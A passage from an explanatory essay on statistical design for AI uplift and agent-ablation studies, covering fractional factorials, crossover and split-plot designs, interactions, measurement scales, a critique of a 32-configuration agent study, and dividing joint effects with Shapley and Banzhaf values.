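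Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution, which *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015) describes as a measure of the amount of aliasing, or mixing of effects. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) sets out the theory of these designs. The four-cell design has resolution III, meaning that main effects are aliased with two-component interactions. Its estimates of main effects are reliable only if those interactions are close to zero, which a researcher cannot check from the four cells.

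### Adding code execution

If the researchers add a fourth switch, code execution (C), the full grid grows to 16 cells. A good half fraction is the eight cells with an even number of components on: none, MS, MO, MC, SO, SC, OC and MSOC. The lecture *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes the same layout in an industrial experiment that used eight runs to test how acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer concentration affect a product's stability. *Acceptability of Four Intervention Components Supporting Medication Adherence* covers a pilot trial of support for women taking breast cancer medication, which also tested four components in eight conditions.

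This half has resolution IV. M's only alias is the three-way interaction of S, O and C, which is often small, so the main effects are much safer than in the four-cell design. The half also includes the bare condition and the full kit. Its weakness is that the interactions between two components are aliases of each other:

- M-by-S with O-by-C,
- M-by-O with S-by-C,
- M-by-C with S-by-O.

The last pair could be a problem in an uplift study, because novices who cannot program need a model to write the code, so M and C probably interact strongly. With only this half of the cells, a researcher could not tell that interaction from one between search and the other model. If M-by-C were +4 and S-by-O were −4, they would cancel and the estimate would be zero. The researchers could separate the two interactions by running the other eight cells later, provided that no company had updated its model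 in the meantime.

A fraction is more likely to be worth this risk when cells are expensive to set up, because it reduces the number of cells but not the number of participants needed. If the researchers put the 160 novices into four cells of 40 instead of eight cells of 20, the estimate of M's effect still compares 80 people with 80. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (Collins, Dziak and Li, 2009) treats the choice of design as a balance between the cost of setting up conditions and the cost of recruiting participants. In a laboratory trial, each extra cell may require its own room, supervision and blocked laptops, so halving the number of cells is a real saving. With an autonomous agent, a new cell is often a few lines in a settings file, so there is less reason to accept aliases.

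Fractional factorials become hard to avoid as the number of components grows. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes the IMPROVE-2 trial, which tested seven components of a treatment for depression. The calculated sample size was 632 people. A full factorial would have split them across 128 cells, with about five people in each.

### When one person works in several cells

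So far each novice has worked in a single cell. In a crossover design, each person works in two or more cells in random order. A novice might do one task with search alone and a similar task with search and M, and half the group would do the task with M first. Comparing each person's own scores removes stable differences in skill. This is especially useful with experts, whose experience varies more than that of novices. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, a crossover needs only a quarter as many people as a trial with separate groups, though each person does two tasks.

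The danger is carry-over, an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second, because people keep what a model taught them. Suppose practice raises everyone's score on the second task by 4 points, and novices who start with M also keep 8 points' worth of knowledge when they no longer have M.

| Order | Score with search | Score with search and M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | 20 | 54 | 34 |
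| M first | 32 | 50 | 18 |

The average difference is 26, but the true effect is 30. Practice raises one difference by 4 and lowers the other by 4, so it cancels. Carry-over affects only one of the two orders, so averaging leaves half of it as bias. Here the bias makes M look weaker than it is, which is an unwelcome error in a safety study. M would look stronger than it is if people who had relied on it did worse than usual after losing it.

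Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but no waiting period removes knowledge. Researchers can choose a second task that uses different knowledge, although the general skill of working with AI may still transfer. They can have everyone do the task without M first, so that nothing people learn from M affects the comparison, but this adds the practice effect and makes the estimate 34. Or they can analyze only the first task, which gives the correct estimate of 50 − 20 = 30 but loses the advantage of the crossover. With agents, researchers can prevent the problem by erasing the agents' memory between runs. Liu could give the same 100 questions to all 32 versions of an agent without any version learning from another.

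A split-plot design sets some switches once per person and others for each task. The name comes from farming, where a treatment such as plowing needs a large plot, but a researcher can vary the fertilizer on small strips within it. In an uplift study, M is a natural choice to set once per person, because people retain what they learn from it. Search is easier to switch on and off between tasks, though people may remember some of what they found.

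The trial then estimates the two switches' effects with different precision. Suppose 80 people do ten tasks each and 40 percent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. That gives 800 scores, but for M's effect the ten scores from one person largely repeat the same information. The usual correction divides 800 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.4 = 4.6, which leaves the equivalent of about 174 independent scores. Treating all 800 as independent would give a standard error for M less than half the correct size. Search varies within each person, so lasting differences in skill cancel out of its estimated effect. They also cancel out of the M-by-S interaction, which compares how much search helped people with and without M. A split-plot trial can therefore estimate that interaction more precisely than separate groups of the same size could.

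In *Multilevel factorial experiments*, Dziak, Nahum-Shani and Collins (2012) used simulations to study a similar arrangement, in which participants belong to clusters such as clinics or schools. They found that statistical power depends on the number of clusters, the number of people in each and how alike those people are. In the example above, each person is a cluster of ten scores, so recruiting more people would improve the estimate of M more than giving the same people more tasks.

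### Incomplete grids

Some grids have holes that no statistician planned. An agent cannot run without a model, a company may refuse access to its product, or money may run out. Suppose the researchers have every cell of the invented study except the full kit. They can fill the hole by assuming that there is no three-way interaction, meaning that any two components affect each other equally whether or not the third is on. The missing score would then be

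50 + 32 + 44 − 30 − 20 − 26 + 10 = 60.

The true score is 54. The 6-point error raises M's apparent contribution to the full kit from 10 to 60 − 44 = 16, which is above the developer's limit of 15. It is safer to narrow the question to people who don't have O. The four cells without O are complete, and in them M adds 20 points without search and 30 with it, an average of 25. That average is a sound estimate for this group and should be labeled as applying only to them.

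A hole can also arise because some participants cannot receive a component, such as when O's owner does not offer it in their country. They can still be randomized for M and search, which makes the trial a partial factorial. In their 2025 guidance, Kahan and colleagues recommend leaving such people out of the comparison for O, since chance did not decide whether they got it. The same applies if O becomes unavailable partway through the study. People who join afterwards can count toward the estimates for M and search, but treating them as "O off" would mix O's effect with whatever else changed between the earlier and later months.

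The following table lists the number of arms each layout needs and the claim it can support, assuming enough participants in every arm.

| Layout | Arms for three components | Arms for *k* components | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full kit against bare condition | 2 | 2 | The bundle adds 44 |
| One component switched, the rest fixed | 2 | 2 | M adds 30 for people with search, with no claim about others |
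| Add one to the bare condition | 4 | *k* + 1 | Alone, M adds 20, S 10 and O 16 |
| Remove one from the full kit | 4 | *k* + 1 | The full kit loses 10 without M, 22 without S and 4 without O |
| Cumulative additions | 4 | *k* + 1 | A split of the 44 that holds for one order of adding |
| Full factorial | 8 | 2<sup>*k*</sup> | Main effects of 16.5, 17.5 and 11.5, the effect in each setting, and all interactions |
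| Half fraction | 4 | 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> | Main effects, if their aliases are close to zero (M appears as 19) |
| Crossover | Any of the above, with each person in several cells | Same | Effects within persons, if carry-over is negligible |
| Split-plot | 8, with some switches set per person and others per task | 2<sup>*k*</sup> | The same effects as the full factorial, with less precision for switches set per person |
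| Incomplete grid | Fewer than 8 | Fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> | Effects inside the complete part, and others only under a stated assumption |

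## Interactions: why the model's effect depends on what else is present

A researcher who has run the full factorial can see which of the other components makes M's effect range from 6 to 30 points. With O off, M adds 20 points for novices without search and 30 for novices with it. The interaction between M and S is the difference between those two differences:

(50 − 20) − (30 − 10) = +10.

In cell names, the interaction is v(MS) − v(S) − v(M) + v(∅). This formula is symmetric in M and S, so the same 10 points are also the amount by which M increases the effect of search, from 10 points to 20. The data give no basis for assigning those points to M rather than to search, so the Shapley value divides them by a rule.

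Two components are complements if together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone, which makes their interaction positive. They are substitutes if they add less than that sum, which makes it negative. With search off, M and O are substitutes because M adds 20 points without O but only 6 with it. Their interaction is (32 − 26) − (30 − 10) = −14.

| Pair | Interaction with the third component off | Interaction with the third component on |
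|---|---|---|
| M and S | +10 | +4 |
| M and O | −14 | −20 |
| S and O | +8 | +2 |

Each pair's interaction is 6 points lower when the third component is on. That −6 is the three-way interaction, and ignoring it is what produced an estimate of 60 instead of 54 for the missing full kit in the incomplete grid. The full kit's score is the bare score plus the three separate gains, the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction:

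10 + (20 + 10 + 16) + (10 − 14 + 8) − 6 = 54.

The positive and negative interactions, +18 and −20, nearly cancel, for a total of −2. This is why the separate gains seemed to explain the whole bundle so well.

### How components come to help or replace each other

Complements often arise because a task has several steps that must all succeed. Suppose a different task has two steps, and novices with no aids have a 25 percent chance of completing the first and a 20 percent chance of completing the second. If the chances are independent, 5 percent of novices finish. Search raises the chance at the first step to 50 percent, and M raises the chance at the second to 80 percent. Then 10 percent finish with search, 20 percent with M, and 40 percent with both. M improves the second step by the same amount with or without search, but it raises the share who finish by 15 percentage points without search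 and 30 with it, because more novices get past the first step when they have search.

Components within an agent can also interact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a retrieval tool that helps only when a summarizer shortens its output. Removing retrieval from the complete agent measures what retrieval adds when the summarizer is present, but measuring what it adds alone requires another arm.

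Substitutes do the same step. If M and O can each solve a problem for half of all novices, and their failures are independent, 75 percent of novices succeed with both. M then adds 50 percentage points alone but 25 when O is present. If M and O fail the same novices, M adds nothing when O is present, and if they never fail the same novice, it adds the full 50. How far one chatbot replaces another therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which can't be determined from their separate scores. Two models can even be complements if they are good at different steps. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt made an early version of this point in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), arguing that people could combine models to do harm that no single model would enable.

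Some combinations work worse than either part alone. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a trial that sent text messages to people who smoked. One set of messages aimed to improve their capability to quit and another their opportunity. Among the 1,310 people with results a month later, 41 percent of those who got neither set had stopped smoking, compared with 43 percent of those who got either set alone and 31 percent of those who got both. The interaction is (31 − 43) − (43 − 41) = −14 points. Each set raised the success rate by 2 points when sent alone but lowered it by 12 when added to the other, so its average effect was a drop of 5 points.

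Factors don't always interact. Walwyn and colleagues also describe the ISIS-2 trial, in which 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, streptokinase (a clot-dissolving drug), both or neither. The two drugs' benefits appeared largely independent, as the researchers had assumed when they chose the design.

### What a single effect leaves out

Suppose every user of M has search, and a share *q* of them also has O. M adds 30 points for those without O and 10 for those with it, so its average effect is

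30(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 30 − 20*q*.

If a fifth of users have O, M adds 26 points on average. If nine tenths have it, M adds 12. The average falls below the developer's 15-point limit when more than three quarters of users have O, even though M hasn't changed. After release, M's average uplift would grow if O's owner withdrew O or raised its price.

An average effect near zero is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that a component rarely mattered or that it helped in some settings and hurt in others. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* (ICML 2026) reports about 4,000 ablations of an agent on 100 data-science competitions. Memory and planning were close to neutral overall, which is consistent with either explanation. The paper also reports that coordination among agents hurt as often as it helped, so an average for that component would hide most of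 its effect.

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) gives an example of a component that helps one agent and not another. One of the memory aids it tests shows an agent the results of the alternatives it has just tried before it proposes another. On 51 database questions, this aid raised accuracy from 27.5 to 39.2 percent when the agent used beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial attempts at each step. With Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of attempts, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 47.1 percent. These changes amount to six more correct answers in one setting and one fewer in the other, so the sample is too small to say much about the aid's true effect, but reporting either result as "the effect of memory" would be a mistake.

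### Floors and ceilings

A test's minimum and maximum scores can make components appear to interact when they don't. Suppose novices score 60 on an easy task with no aids, M adds 30 points, search adds 20, and neither changes the other's effect. Novices with both should score 110, but the test stops at 100. M therefore appears to add only 20 points when search is present, and a researcher would conclude that the two are substitutes.

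A ceiling on scores can also hide an interaction. Suppose novices score 60 out of 100 with nothing, 75 with search and 85 with M, and that M and search are complements, so that having both would bring novices to 110 if the scale went that high. The recorded score is 100, so M appears to add 25 points with or without search, and the interaction doesn't show. A floor can make an interaction look stronger than it is. If a task is so hard that nobody scores anything without both aids, the two will look like perfect complements, even if each one alone brought people much closer to succeeding.

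Psychologists have met this problem in experiments on the attentional blink, the tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. They disagreed about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveyed the experiments and found that in every one that reported an interaction between difficulty and the blink, accuracy in the different conditions converged near 100 percent. The accuracy curves stayed roughly parallel in the experiments without the interaction, so a ceiling on accuracy could explain the entire disagreement.

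Standard tests give little protection against floor and ceiling effects. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated two-by-two experiments and found that floors and ceilings kept the tests from detecting real interactions. The usual F-test also got some interactions wrong, with or without a ceiling. Transforming the scores helped only if the transformation suited the kind of ceiling.

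It is better to choose tasks on which every cell, including the full kit, scores well away from the minimum and maximum. Li and Tao did something similar by using the older Claude Haiku 3.5 on three of their four benchmarks. They judged that the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already scored 76.5 percent on the database questions, left too little room for memory to help. But this meant measuring memory's effect on a model that fewer people would choose, and a stronger model might gain less from the same aid for reasons unrelated to the maximum score. In an uplift study, the researcher can't swap the model under test and has to change the task instead.

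### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether two components interact can depend on how the researcher expresses their effects. In the two-step task, 5 percent succeed with neither aid, 10 percent with search alone, 20 percent with M alone and 40 percent with both.

| Scale | M's effect without search | M's effect with search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 − 5 = 15 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 30 − 15 = 15 points |
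| Ratio of success rates | 20 / 5 = 4 | 40 / 10 = 4 | 4 / 4 = 1, so none |
| Ratio of odds | 0.25 / 0.0526 = 4.75 | 0.667 / 0.111 = 6 | 6 / 4.75 ≈ 1.26 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 percent success rate gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. On both ratio scales, 1 means no interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) points out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. The exception is when one of the components has no effect, because then there is nothing to combine on any scale. The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the invented study, M and search are complements by 10 points, but M triples the score of novices without search and multiplies the score of novices with search by only 2.5, so they are substitutes when measured by the ratio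 of scores.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In a lung cancer study they use as an example, the risk relative to people with neither exposure was 10.2 with asbestos alone, 21.7 with smoking alone and 43.1 with both. If the risks multiplied, the last figure would have been about 221. If the excess risks added, it would have been 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, and the gap between that and 43.1 could be due to chance. The exposures therefore interact strongly when risks are compared as ratios, but may not interact at all when they are compared as differences.

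The researchers wanted to know whether health services should make a special effort to help asbestos workers stop smoking. That depends on how many cancers the effort would prevent, so differences were the right scale. Differences are also the right scale for uplift studies that inform a release decision, which depends on how many additional successes the model would produce. Among 1,000 people attempting the two-step task, M produces 150 additional successes if they have no search and 300 if they do, even though the ratio is 4 in both cases. The ratio is more useful for understanding the mechanism, since it correctly suggests that M and search act on separate steps. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because with three available they could easily find one that supports a preferred conclusion.

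If a component raises scores in one setting and lowers them in another, any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher will preserve this sign reversal. Sign reversals are therefore especially interesting when they are real.

### Leaving the interaction out of the analysis

Many researchers run a factorial and then analyze it as though there were no interactions. Economists call a regression with every interaction the long model, and one without them the short model. In the four cells where novices have search, M and O are each either off (coded 0) or on (coded 1). M's coefficient in the long model is its effect without O, which is 30 points. In the short model with equal groups, it is the average of M's effects with and without O, which is 20 points. The short model's standard error is smaller by a factor of √2 because the comparison uses twice as many people.

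Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments that leading economics journals published between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, which leaves out the interactions. When the three economists used the long model, which includes them, more than half of the results lost statistical significance. The evidence for what each treatment does by itself was therefore much weaker than readers of those articles would have thought. This does not mean that half of the findings were false, because the long model is less precise, and some results would probably have lost significance even if the interactions were truly zero.

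Testing the interaction first and dropping it if it is not significant can miss a large interaction. Suppose 64 novices with search are divided equally among the four cells, and scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 20. If the true interaction between M and O is −20 points, its estimate has a standard error of 4 × 20 / √64 = 10, and the test has only about an even chance of detecting it. In nearly half of such studies, the researcher would drop an interaction as large as M's average effect and report that M adds about 20 points for everybody, when it really adds 30 for novices without O and 10 for those with it.

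The two-stage procedure is unreliable even when there is no interaction. Walwyn and colleagues trace this criticism through the medical literature, citing Hung, who showed in 1993 that the procedure can produce more false positives than the stated 5 percent, and Kahan, who showed in 2013 that its estimates can be biased even when the true interaction is zero. Reporting the interaction with its interval is more informative. If the study of 64 people estimated an interaction of −15, the 95 percent interval would run from about −35 to +5. Readers could then see that the study had not ruled out an interaction big enough to change the release decision.

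Significance tests can also suggest an interaction when there is little evidence of one. Li and Tao tested reflection, in which a model writes down lessons from its earlier attempts. They concluded that its benefit depends on the search method because the benefit was significant with tree search but not with five independent attempts. On the database questions, reflection raised accuracy by 11.8 points with tree search and by 9.8 points with five attempts. The interaction is the 2-point difference between those gains, which is one question out of 51. Their knowledge-graph questions give better support for an interaction, with gains of 11.6 and 1.4 points, but the test there should also be of the difference between the gains.

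Statisticians have argued about this since factorial designs were new. In 1935 Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want to know what a treatment does in a particular setting, and that a factorial with few replicates measures this poorly. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the main effect was the effect in a particular setting, and that only a factorial could reveal the interactions that worried Neyman. Two years later he said that researchers who test one factor and guess at the best levels of the others are like ostriches. Walwyn and colleagues think the two sides were answering different questions. In a balanced factorial, the main effect validly estimates an average effect, however large the interactions are. The mistake comes only when someone reads it as the effect of the treatment alone.

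The size of a published interaction coefficient depends on how the analyst codes the factors. In the smoking trial, the interaction on the log-odds scale is −0.14 if off and on are coded as −1 and +1, and −0.56 if they are coded as 0 and 1. The data and the significance test are identical, so anyone comparing interactions across papers needs to check the coding.

### Thirty-two versions of one agent

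Liu tested every combination of five components, so readers can use the published scores to check claims about interactions directly. The models were Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu ran only some of the combinations on the Qwen and Claude models. In total, the study covered 118 configurations and more than 32,000 graded answers.

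The best-supported result is that on HotpotQA the 8-billion-parameter model did better with tools alone than with all five components, averaging 0.233 versus 0.177 over ten random seeds. Tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs (*p* = 0.023), and the difference remains significant without the run in which Liu first noticed the pattern (*p* = 0.046). Liu lists repeated runs for ten larger scaffolds, and all ten averaged less than tools alone, although four of those differences could easily be chance.

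On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the best scaffold was instead tools with structured reasoning and self-reflection, which got 43 percent right. The complete agent got 24 percent, barely more than tools alone. Planning seems to have been the main problem. Self-reflection was part of the best scaffold, although adding it to tools had lowered the score on HotpotQA. The mathematics results come from a single run of 100 questions, so the 95 percent interval around the best score is 33 to 53 percent.

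Liu emphasizes that some subset of the components matched or beat the complete agent in all six combinations of model and benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 32 scaffolds were equally good, the complete one would come out on top by chance only once in 32 tries. The best scaffold's score is also likely to be inflated. The standard deviation between runs on HotpotQA was typically about 0.04, so if all 16 scaffolds with tools had the same true score, the best of them would appear about 0.07 better than it was, on average. When Liu repeated the run with tools alone, the score did fall by 0.05.

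In the paper's most striking interaction, the effect of structured reasoning changed sign depending on what else the agent had. Adding it to tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and self-reflection raised the score by 0.094. Both figures come from one run.

| Components | Score in one run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
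| Tools, self-reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, self-reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tools, planning, structured reasoning, self-reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

Over ten runs the loss shrinks from 0.068 to 0.018, which is not distinguishable from zero. Liu does not list a ten-run average for tools, planning and self-reflection, so the gain can't be checked the same way. But the score with structured reasoning fell from 0.254 to 0.170, close to the 0.160 that the agent without it got in the single run. The reversal may well be noise, because Liu picked it from 325 comparisons built from the same 32 scores, and none of the 20 largest discrepancies was individually significant after correction for that many tests.

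The table does contain a smaller interaction that may be real. With tools on, structured reasoning and self-reflection each lower the score when added alone, but lower it less when added together. In the single run, their interaction is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. The ten-run averages give +0.045, which is about twice its standard error if the four averages are independent.

Elsewhere Liu concludes almost the opposite, that the effects are mainly additive and developers can judge each component independently. Liu bases this on a regression with five main effects and no interactions, which explains 91.6 percent of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding all ten two-way interactions raises this only to 93.7 percent and makes the regression worse at predicting scores left out of the fit.

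Most of that 91.6 percent comes from the tool switch, which alone explains about 86 percent of the variation, according to a calculation from Liu's published scores. The 16 agents with tools average 0.204 and the 16 without them 0.043. A regression could therefore fit well overall and still be badly wrong about everything else. Among the 16 agents with tools, where the other components matter most, main effects explain only about 37 percent of the variation. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.04, roughly the same as the variation between repeated runs, so it could be noise, interactions or both, and single-run scores cannot separate them. The model with interactions predicts poorly, but this doesn't rule interactions out, because the model has to estimate 16 numbers from 32 noisy scores.

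The tool switch also added instructions for submitting a final answer. Agents without tools didn't get these instructions, which Liu acknowledges partly explains their near-zero scores. This created a floor effect in the half of the grid without tools. An agent that can't submit answers properly gains little from better reasoning, so some of the apparent value of tools, and some of their interaction with the other components, may come from the answer format.

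The same caution applies to Liu's Shapley values.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Self-reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Liu writes that tools account for 70 percent of the scaffold's value on HotpotQA, a share calculated after making the negative values positive. The value for tools, 0.177, exceeds the complete agent's gain of 0.163 over the bare model because planning and memory have negative values on this task. Memory's values are small and change sign between the two tasks. Planning is negative on both, and its 95 percent interval on HotpotQA, from −0.055 to −0.003, just excludes zero. Despite this negative average, in the single run planning raised the score of the agent with tools, memory and structured reasoning from 0.183 to 0.210.

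Liu also tried to rule out prompt length as the cause of the interference. Agents with two or four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while agents with meaningless padding of the same length scored 0.031 and 0.024. But scores that low are typical of agents without tools, so the comparison may mostly repeat the effect of removing tools. A better test would add the padding to an agent that keeps its tools. The wording and order of the prompts also affected the results. The agent with only tools beat the complete agent in all three paraphrased versions of the prompts, by 3, 20 and 13 percent, but the ranking of the scaffolds changed considerably between versions. In a preliminary test of the agent with planning and tools, the best order of the instructions scored 62 percent higher than the worst. Two studies that both report a "planning and tools" cell could therefore have tested rather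 different agents.

The additional components hurt larger models less. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the smaller Llama's single-run score by 0.072 and raised the larger one's by the same amount, though the larger model ran only once and in a compressed version. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu reports that all eight scaffolds scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu suggests that unneeded instructions don't disrupt a capable model. It may also plan and check its work without them, or the limit of four steps per question may have held every version to the same score. Liu separately reports that memory lowered Haiku's score by 5 percent in one comparison, but that is a drop of about 0.02, which is too large to fit within the reported range of 0.003.

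## Dividing a joint effect with Shapley values

An interaction belongs to all the components that produce it, so splitting the bundle's 44 points among M, search and the other model requires a rule as well as data. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how the members of a group should divide what they earn together, given what every smaller group would have earned. In an uplift study, the members (game theorists call them players) are the components, and the earnings are the cell scores v(*S*).

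### Averaging over the orders

Shapley's rule adds the components one at a time, credits each with the change in the total when it is added, and averages each component's credits over every possible order. Three components can be added in six orders.

| Order of adding | Credit to M | Credit to S | Credit to O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, S, O | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| M, O, S | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| S, M, O | 30 | 10 | 4 |
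| S, O, M | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| O, M, S | 6 | 22 | 16 |
| O, S, M | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 17 | 11 |

Every row sums to 44, and so do the averages.

The usual formula groups together the orders that give a component the same credit. For component *i* among *n* components, it is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − v(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. M comes first in two of the six orders, right after search in one, right after O in one, and last in two. Its value is therefore 20/3 + 30/6 + 6/6 + 10/3 = 16.

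Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the properties that the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) and most other treatments call axioms. The theorem assumes that the empty group has a value of zero, so we first subtract the bare score of 10 from every cell in the invented study.

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gain of the full kit over the bare condition.
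- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two part-scores, a component's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the parts.

None of these refers to how often people have each combination in real life. The formula gives the order "O, M, S" a sixth of the weight even if nobody would take up the aids in that order.

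### Who gets the interactions

Shapley values can also be calculated in a way that shows how they divide interactions. The economist John Harsanyi split a group's earnings into dividends, where a dividend is the part of a group's result that no smaller group within it accounts for. For a single component, the dividend is the gain over the bare condition, and for a pair it is the two-way interaction with everything else off. The Shapley value gives each component its own dividend plus an equal share of every joint dividend it takes part in.

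| Dividend | Points | To M | To S | To O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 20 | 20 | | |
| S alone | 10 | | 10 | |
| O alone | 16 | | | 16 |
| M and S | +10 | +5 | +5 | |
| M and O | −14 | −7 | | −7 |
| S and O | +8 | | +4 | +4 |
| M, S and O | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 44 | 16 | 17 | 11 |

So M gets 20 + 10/2 − 14/2 − 6/3 = 16. The points in the second column come from the experiment, but the equal splits in the other columns are a convention. If we gave M none of the joint dividends, it would get 20, its contribution when added first. If we gave it all of them, it would get 20 + 10 − 14 − 6 = 10, its contribution when added last. With more data, we could estimate the 10 points from M and search more precisely, but we still couldn't show that half of them belong to M.

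The equal split follows from symmetry and additivity. In an imaginary study where M and search each add nothing alone but add 10 points when used together, the two are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 5 points each. The real table is a sum of imaginary studies of this kind, and by additivity each factor's share in the real table is the sum of its shares in those studies. The joint effect is therefore split equally even though M and search are not interchangeable in the real table.

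Search engines existed before chatbots, so one could reasonably prefer a split that credits M with whatever changed when it was added to search. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Frye and colleagues that allows this by averaging over only some of the orders, such as those that put causes before their effects. If we keep only the three orders in which search comes before M, M gets 16.7 points, search 12.7 and O 14.7. Search drops from the largest share to the smallest, although the cell scores are unchanged.

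### The main effect is a Banzhaf value

Game theorists call the factorial main effect the Banzhaf value, after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it to measure voting power. The main effects of M, search and O are 16.5, 17.5 and 11.5, which sum to 45.5 instead of 44.

The extra 1.5 points come from the three-way dividend of −6 points. The Shapley value gives each of the three components a third of it, or −2, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, or −1.5, and so assigns only −4.5 in total. Both rules split a pair's dividend equally between its members, so they would agree if the three-way interaction were zero, as they always do when there are only two components.

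The Banzhaf value is M's average contribution when a coin toss decides whether each of the other components is present. For the Shapley value, we first choose at random how many others are present, with every number equally likely, and then choose at random which ones. This gives more weight to cases where few or nearly all of the others are present. With ten components, M's gain when no other component is present has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value but 1/512 in the Banzhaf value (the main effect).

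The weights also affect precision. Suppose the average in each cell has an independent standard error of *s*.

| Estimate of M's contribution | Weights on the cells | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect (Banzhaf) | 1/4 on all eight | 0.71*s* |
| Shapley value | 1/3 on four, 1/6 on four | 0.75*s* |
| One difference, such as MSO − SO | 1 on two | 1.41*s* |

The Shapley value is almost as precise as the main effect with three components, but with ten components its standard error is more than three times the main effect's, because the Shapley value relies heavily on a few cells.

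Precision is a bigger problem when a reader wants to rank the components. With 160 novices, 20 in each cell, and a standard deviation of 20 within cells, *s* is about 4.5 points. M's Shapley value then has a standard error of about 3.3. Search's value is 17 and M's is 16, but the standard error of that difference is *s*, or 4.5 points. A chart of Shapley values without error bars would rank search first without showing this uncertainty. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point would take 12,800 novices.

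### The list of players

A researcher has to decide what counts as one component before applying the rule. M and O are both chatbots, so a researcher might treat them as a single player. Search then comes either before the pair, where it adds 10 points, or after it, where it adds 54 − 32 = 22. Its share becomes (10 + 22)/2 = 16 instead of 17, and the two models together get 28 instead of 27. Grouping the models removes the orders in which search comes between them, where it adds 20 or 18 points.

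The Owen value keeps the groups together but gives each member a share. As Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents that Matter*, it averages each member's contribution first over the order in which the groups join and then over the order within each group. With M and O in one group and search in the other, four orders remain. M adds 20, 6, 30 and 10 points in these orders and O adds 2, 16, 4 and 24, so M gets 16.5 and O gets 11.5. These shares equal their main effects, because each combination of the other two components again has a weight of one quarter. Search stays at 16.

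Splitting a player can have a larger effect than merging two. Kumar and colleagues show that when a data set contains two copies of the same variable, counting the copy as a separate player changes every share, including those of unrelated variables. The same could happen in an uplift study if the researchers added a second product that runs O and having both products were no better than having one.

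| Players | M | S | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, S, O | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| M and O merged, S | 28 for the pair | 16 | (in the pair) |
| M and O grouped (Owen value) | 16.5 | 16 | 11.5 |
| M, S, O and a copy of O | 13.2 | 17.8 | 6.5 for each copy |

M's share falls from 16 to 13.2 and O's combined share rises from 11 to 13, although no novice's score changes. This happens because some version of O now comes before M in more of the orders and provides part of the gain that M would otherwise add. M still adds 20 when added first and 10 when added last. Researchers who report Shapley values should therefore explain why they chose their list of components, ideally in a plan written before they have the results.

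### When nothing works without the model

Giving an agent a score of zero in cells without a model also affects the shares. Suppose an agent scores 20 with the model alone, 60 with the model and a tool, and zero without the model. The model adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is (20 + 60)/2 = 40. The tool adds nothing if it comes first and 40 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is (0 + 40)/2 = 20.

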